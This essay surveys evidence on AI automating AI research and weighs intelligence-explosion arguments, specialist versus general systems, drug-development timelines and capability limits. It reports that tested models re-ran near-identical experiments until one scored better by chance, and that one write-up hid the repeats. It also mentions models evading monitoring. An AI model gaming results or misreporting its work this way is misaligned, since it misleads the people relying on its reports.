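Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and analyze the results.

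On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces this to 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although they had acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats.

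The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. They still couldn't match its result, so the difficulty lies in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

The test's main weakness is that it covers only one invention. Epoch AI also picked a human method that had already succeeded, whereas most human attempts at new methods presumably fail. The models' results would compare better with those of a typical researcher with the same budget.

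Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used broader questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one, plus chip time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as they would for a leading conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

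The two agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired a set of crashing servers, although nine of the eleven experts who had answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck. But the agents showed poor judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use, so more computing power would not have helped them. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviews of their drafts never recommended acceptance. One lenient outside reviewing program did recommend it for early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. They responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach.

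Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. However, companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from tuning systems to improve a known score, agents like these could already contribute a lot.

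### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

People and AI working together may make faster progress long before AI can do a project alone. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other work records and rated tasks from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. "Leads" is level 4, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't reach level 5 in any of the work measured.

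Anthropic rated its own work, and there is no standard method for doing so. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The 26 percent figure also measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 percent faster. The speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller because people spend time supervising it.

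From August 12 to October 29, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They measured how quickly scores had risen on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

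METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate has several weaknesses, some of which METR itself described. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Allowing for such problems, METR estimated the true acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times.

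The scale of such an index also affects whether progress appears to double in speed. Chalmers noted that an intelligence explosion on one scale can disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. If the index gives too many points for recent improvements, steady progress will look like acceleration.

Employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this very little weight. A programmer who finishes a task 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

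Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

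METR's report is the best evidence of acceleration so far, because its researchers saw data that no outsider had seen and reached their own conclusions. It shows that AI probably speeds up AI research a good deal, but not that this will lead to runaway acceleration. Progress could double in speed once, as AI takes over the easier parts of the work, and then stay at the new pace. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

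### The argument in late 2026

Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, covers both sides of the recent debate. In September, the writer Ramez Naam gave four reasons to think that an intelligence explosion was not close. He argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and that each gain in ability would bring a smaller gain in research speed. He also argued that further progress would require exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

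METR's report contradicts the last point, but Naam could hardly have known that in September. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. They conclude from a model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is a reason to think β is above zero, but to rule out an explosion they would also have to show that β is greater than λ, or that a shortage of computing power will hold the research back.

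The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became more confident in fast progress in November, largely because of what AI had done in mathematics. Patel argues that in AI research, as in mathematics, researchers can check results and make progress by trying many things and combining ideas from neighboring fields. AI already works about ten times as fast as people. Patel estimates that an automated researcher, which would also work nights and weekends, would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human.

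The comparison is weakest on how much computation checking takes. A computer can check a proof with very little, while testing a new training method may take thousands of hours of chip time. At λ = 0.5, fifty times the research effort would make progress about seven times as fast if computing power were not a constraint. If experiments were as hard to replace as in the first row of the table above, the same increase in effort would make progress only about 16 percent faster.

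Epoch AI's test also weakens Patel's case, because the models had a clear score to improve and still found nothing comparable to the human method. But the test only shows what models could do when it was run. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and a similar test in mathematics would have been just as discouraging.

### Does the outcome depend on an explosion?

Smith doubts that this is the right argument to have, partly for policy reasons. Many people want to slow AI down so that safety research can catch up. Smith replies that halving the pace of progress would only delay an explosion from, say, 2032 to 2037, and that nobody could make AI safe during one. The second claim is much less certain than the first, and even a few years could help if researchers used them to prepare.

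Smith's other reason bears more directly on the economy. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at this rate, Smith expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, which might feel much the same as an explosion to those living through it.

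The economic effects could also be sudden even if AI improved smoothly. Firms usually adopt a technology once it becomes good enough to be worth the cost. Smith cites studies of electric power and computer-controlled machines in which productivity then rose quickly until the gains ran out, and calls these episodes "little local Singularities". An AI system that is right 90 percent of the time may be useless for a company's accounts, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time could take over the job within a year. But industries would reach that point at different times, so a series of sudden changes could add up to fairly smooth growth across the economy.

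Smith's argument works only if steady progress continues, and so far that progress has required rapidly growing spending on chips and data centers. If investors stopped increasing that spending before AI could do most jobs, better software might be the only quick way to reach that point, and the strength of the self-improving loop would matter a great deal. If they keep increasing it, an explosion may affect when machines can do those jobs more than whether they ever can.

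## Do the largest benefits require machines as general as people?

Some researchers think many specialized systems could bring the same benefits as a single general machine, with less danger. Others think the largest gains depend on a machine that can run a whole project by itself. Drug development is a useful test case because the industry has good figures on how long each stage takes and how often it fails.

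### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler set out the best-known alternative to a single general machine, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. To plan a bridge, one service might propose designs and another test their strength, and people would choose among the designs.

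Some services would develop new ones by collecting data, training a model and testing it. Together, the services could then learn to do nearly anything people wanted, although no single service could do everything or would have goals beyond its current task.

Drexler's proposal does without a general agent but still allows the self-improving loop. If AI services speed up the research that produces better AI services, progress can accelerate much as Good expected. The improvements would be spread over many systems, and people could decide which ones to adopt.

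AI companies now work partly this way. Staff at Anthropic, for example, give research tasks to many separate copies of Claude. But one general-purpose model does most of these tasks, whereas Drexler imagined many different kinds of systems.

### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AGI is the wrong goal because even people aren't general. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it. They propose aiming instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new.

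One of their arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. If every string is equally likely, no method will be right more than half the time. A method does well only by making assumptions that suit its problem.

The theorem is weak evidence about useful work, because it gives noise the same weight as problems people care about. Real tasks share grammar, arithmetic, and cause and effect, so learning one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument from "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a model's capacity and training on one makes it worse at another. They doubt that a system trained both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

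They also accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods relying on more computing power tend to beat methods relying on human knowledge. But they reply that although future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein program, training the program on proteins will still help.

Part of the disagreement is about what "general" means. A system that could learn any useful task would be general in the ordinary sense, even if it then produced a separate specialized system for each task.

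### Avoiding a dangerous combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep powerful AI but avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He defines AGI as this combination in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and a driverless taxi is autonomous but does only one job. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without acting on its own.

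Aguirre would let companies build "Tool AI", in which at least one of the three properties is missing or weaker, and connect these tools into larger systems that people oversee. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and would make developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. He expects tools to transform medicine and speed up science without AGI.

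Choosing a cap on computing power that stops the right systems may be hard. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. A cap at that level, which is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have allowed those models, including some that can already work for long periods without help.

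### Where general models have overtaken specialists

General-purpose models have already beaten some systems built for particular fields. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 to answer medical questions, and it scored 86.5 percent on questions modeled on the American medical licensing exam. In November 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored 90.2 percent on the same questions with better prompting.

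Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on a problem. A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. General models have since helped settle problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

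Developers first train a model to predict a huge variety of text, a stage called pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as pretraining improved, and that nobody could have said beforehand at what point they would appear.

Specialized systems such as chess programs, weather models and AlphaFold still lead where the important data are not text. But a general model doesn't have to replace them, because it can run them. A model that can open a chess program plays as well as the program does. The better comparison is therefore between people and a general model as coordinators of specialized systems.

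### Who joins up the steps?

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes "societies" of small expert models. Each would learn from carefully organized knowledge of its own field, such as a map of how diseases, genes and drugs are related. A small general model, the orchestrator, would divide each question among the experts and combine their answers. If asked to evaluate a new drug, it might send the chemistry to one expert and the legal questions to another. Only the relevant experts would run, which would save energy, and an owner could replace one expert without retraining the others.

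This design moves much of the difficulty to the orchestrator. If the chemistry expert finds that a drug may harm the liver, the orchestrator has to work out that the trial should exclude heavy drinkers, that finding patients will therefore take longer, and that a rival drug may now be a better investment. Each of these conclusions draws on several fields. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work suggest that this kind of judgment is harder for the models than most of the individual steps in the work.

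Long projects also give errors more chances to accumulate. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a simple formula, in which e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps:

chance of finishing without an error = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1 percent per step, a 100-step project has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error, and a 500-step project has less than a 1 percent chance. This calculation has been used as an argument against today's language models, but it assumes that mistakes are never repaired. A system that caught and fixed nine out of ten errors would finish the 100 steps correctly 90 percent of the time. Catching errors often takes broad knowledge, so the need for reliability is also a reason to want a general system.

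### Tools and agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act will outcompete systems which only advise, partly because people are slow. If a project requires 1,000 decisions in a row and a person takes half a working day to approve each one, the approvals take 500 working days, or about two years, even if the tool's advice is instant.

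Gwern's other reason is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic somewhere along a scale of 1,000 doses. A system that tests doses at random may need hundreds of tests to find the threshold, while one that chooses each dose can halve the remaining range every time and find it in ten.

The GitHub study of programmers offers some support, since releases rose more with a set of tools that included agents than with autocomplete alone. But the agents were also newer and ran on better models, so their autonomy may explain only part of the difference.

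Neither of Gwern's reasons shows that an agent must be unsupervised. A tool can recommend the next dose to test and let a person approve it. If people approved only the 50 most serious of the 1,000 decisions, the approvals would add 25 working days instead of 500. An agent could therefore keep much of its advantage under rules like Aguirre's, as long as someone could tell in advance which decisions were serious.

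### A new drug, stage by stage

The figures below come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), in which Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly combined Lilly's data with industry averages.

| Stage | Typical years | Share of projects that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 20% |
| Turning it into a promising compound | 1.5 | 25% |
| Improving the compound | 2.0 | 15% |
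| Safety tests in animals and cells | 1.0 | 31% |
| Phase I trial: is it safe in people? | 1.5 | 46% |
| Phase II trial: does it seem to work? | 2.5 | 66% |
| Phase III trial: does it work in a large group? | 2.5 | 30% |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 9% |
| **Whole project** | **13.5** | **96%** |

About 12 percent of the drugs that enter human trials reach patients. Companies spend about $873 million for each success, including spending on failures but excluding the cost of tying up money for years. More recently, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that only 8 percent of drugs entering trials from 2011 to 2020 won approval, and that trials and approval took 10.5 years.

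The next table uses the older figures to estimate what different kinds of AI could save.

| Change | Years to launch | Success rate in human trials | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 12% | $873 million |
| Discovery becomes instant and free | 9 | 12% | $654 million |
| AI screens out half of future failures before human trials | 13.5 | 21% | About $700 million |
| Both, and later stages take half the time and money | 4.5 | 21% | About $240 million |

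Instant discovery removes the first three stages. It saves a third of the time but only a quarter of the cost, because most of the money goes to later stages. It doesn't make a drug any more likely to work.

The screening estimate assumes that AI never rejects a good drug. Of every 100 drugs entering trials, about 12 now succeed and 88 fail. Removing 44 of the failures leaves 12 successes among 56 drugs, or 21 percent. Successful drugs wouldn't arrive any sooner, but the same spending on trials could produce about 40 percent more of them.

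Specialized systems could do much of this. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues found that molecules discovered with AI passed Phase I trials 80 to 90 percent of the time, far above the usual rate. They passed Phase II only about 40 percent of the time, close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. AI seems to have helped companies find safer molecules more than it helped them choose what those molecules should target. Human genetics can help with that choice. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials when genetic evidence linked their target to the disease.

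The last row adds a system that can run the project. It would plan trials, find patients, watch for side effects and write the application, with no delays between stages. If this halved the later stages, which is only an assumption, automating the project would save 4.5 years, as much as instant discovery does. Health authorities could achieve part of this saving without AI by simplifying their rules.

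Trials and approval would still take 4 of the remaining 4.5 years. Researchers have to wait two years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over two years. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new drug within 12 months of receiving the application and a priority drug within eight. More machine intelligence shortens these periods only if it makes the evidence clearer or leads people to require less of it.

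### Decades of biology in years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Many copies would work together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

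Amodei's forecast depends on general machines. He describes a virtual biologist that does everything a human biologist does, including designing experiments and directing laboratory robots or human assistants. A tool that only analyzed existing data would achieve much less.

The argument depends on a small number of discoveries. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new method of measuring or changing living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He gives three reasons to think that more talent could raise the rate at least tenfold:

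- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often began small, with little money, so large budgets were not what they needed most.

The CRISPR example is ambiguous because biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to learn how the system worked. A genius without those results might not have seen the use for it either.

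Amodei rejects the idea of a singularity that would transform the world in days, because growing cells and building equipment take time. He is also very skeptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments have to be repeated. He expects AI to improve itself, but thinks extra intelligence will bring diminishing returns. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stay near the level of the best people for 5 to 10 years. But even a far more intelligent machine would have to wait for slow experiments unless it could predict their results.

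On trials, Amodei observes that many are slow because most drugs barely work. Statistics support him. A common rule for the number of patients in each group of a trial is:

patients per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A trial of a weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs only 25. Trials of strong drugs could therefore finish much sooner, although finding rare side effects would still take large groups.

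His main example is the COVID vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months and could have approved in about two. Moderna finished designing its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but it took another 11 months of work to get emergency authorization in the United States that December. The clinical trials were unusually fast, because infections were so common that researchers soon had enough cases to compare.

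How much medicine could gain in a decade depends on how often researchers can finish a project, learn from it and try again. If a project takes 9 years even when discovery is instant, they get one full attempt. At 4.5 years they get two, and at Amodei's figure of about one year they get ten. His forecast allows for "a few tries", so it depends on shorter trials as well as on intelligence. The forecast is least plausible for aging, which takes decades to observe, unless researchers find early signs that reliably predict a longer life.

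### Should AI have a limit above human ability?

Governments and companies also have to consider whether machines should become far more capable than people, if they can. In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because its benefits were so large. Altman and Brockman put more weight on limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, which proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than have humans lose control.

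Their preferred measure, used alongside other tests, is perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that it hasn't seen:

perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the correct next token)

L is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model with a loss of 0.99 is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking mathematical results began to appear at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

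Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but thinks a limit on loss alone would fail, mainly because it ignores the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

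| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Mowshowitz similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart.

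Kaplan also warns that developers could deliberately worsen a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model that never writes the letter Z gives it zero probability, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

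Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unwanted behavior. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

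Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues add that existing pretrained models might be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They still support the limit as a start, especially if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Otherwise companies could save up improvements and use them all at once when the limit rose.

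### What a limit would cost

The benefit lost to a limit depends on where the limit is and how long it lasts. A limit at a loss of 0.80 would have delayed the models that produced the recent mathematical breakthroughs, along with models that are very good at hacking. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at the next level, so nobody can list the benefits that a limit there would delay.

A limit on general models wouldn't have to affect AlphaFold or weather forecasting, or restrict the number of copies, and firms could still use existing models more widely. Much of Amodei's forecast depends on a great many excellent researchers working quickly, so a limit slightly above the best human scientists might preserve most of the gain. A limit at the level of an average scientist would lose much more of it, because he expects the largest gains to come from rare discoveries.

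In the drug example, a machine far more intelligent than any person would be most useful for choosing targets and predicting failures. It would do much less to shorten the wait for patients' results. If people accepted its predictions instead of some trials, a limit on such machines would sacrifice more of the benefit, but people would first need evidence that the predictions were reliable.

Even a short delay could lead to many deaths. About 10 million people die of cancer each year. Suppose new treatments would prevent a tenth of those deaths. If a limit delayed the treatments by a year, about a million people would die who could have lived longer. A 1 in 8,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone also amounts to about a million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than 1 in 8,000 should accept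 the delay, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that companies would waste the year, should not.
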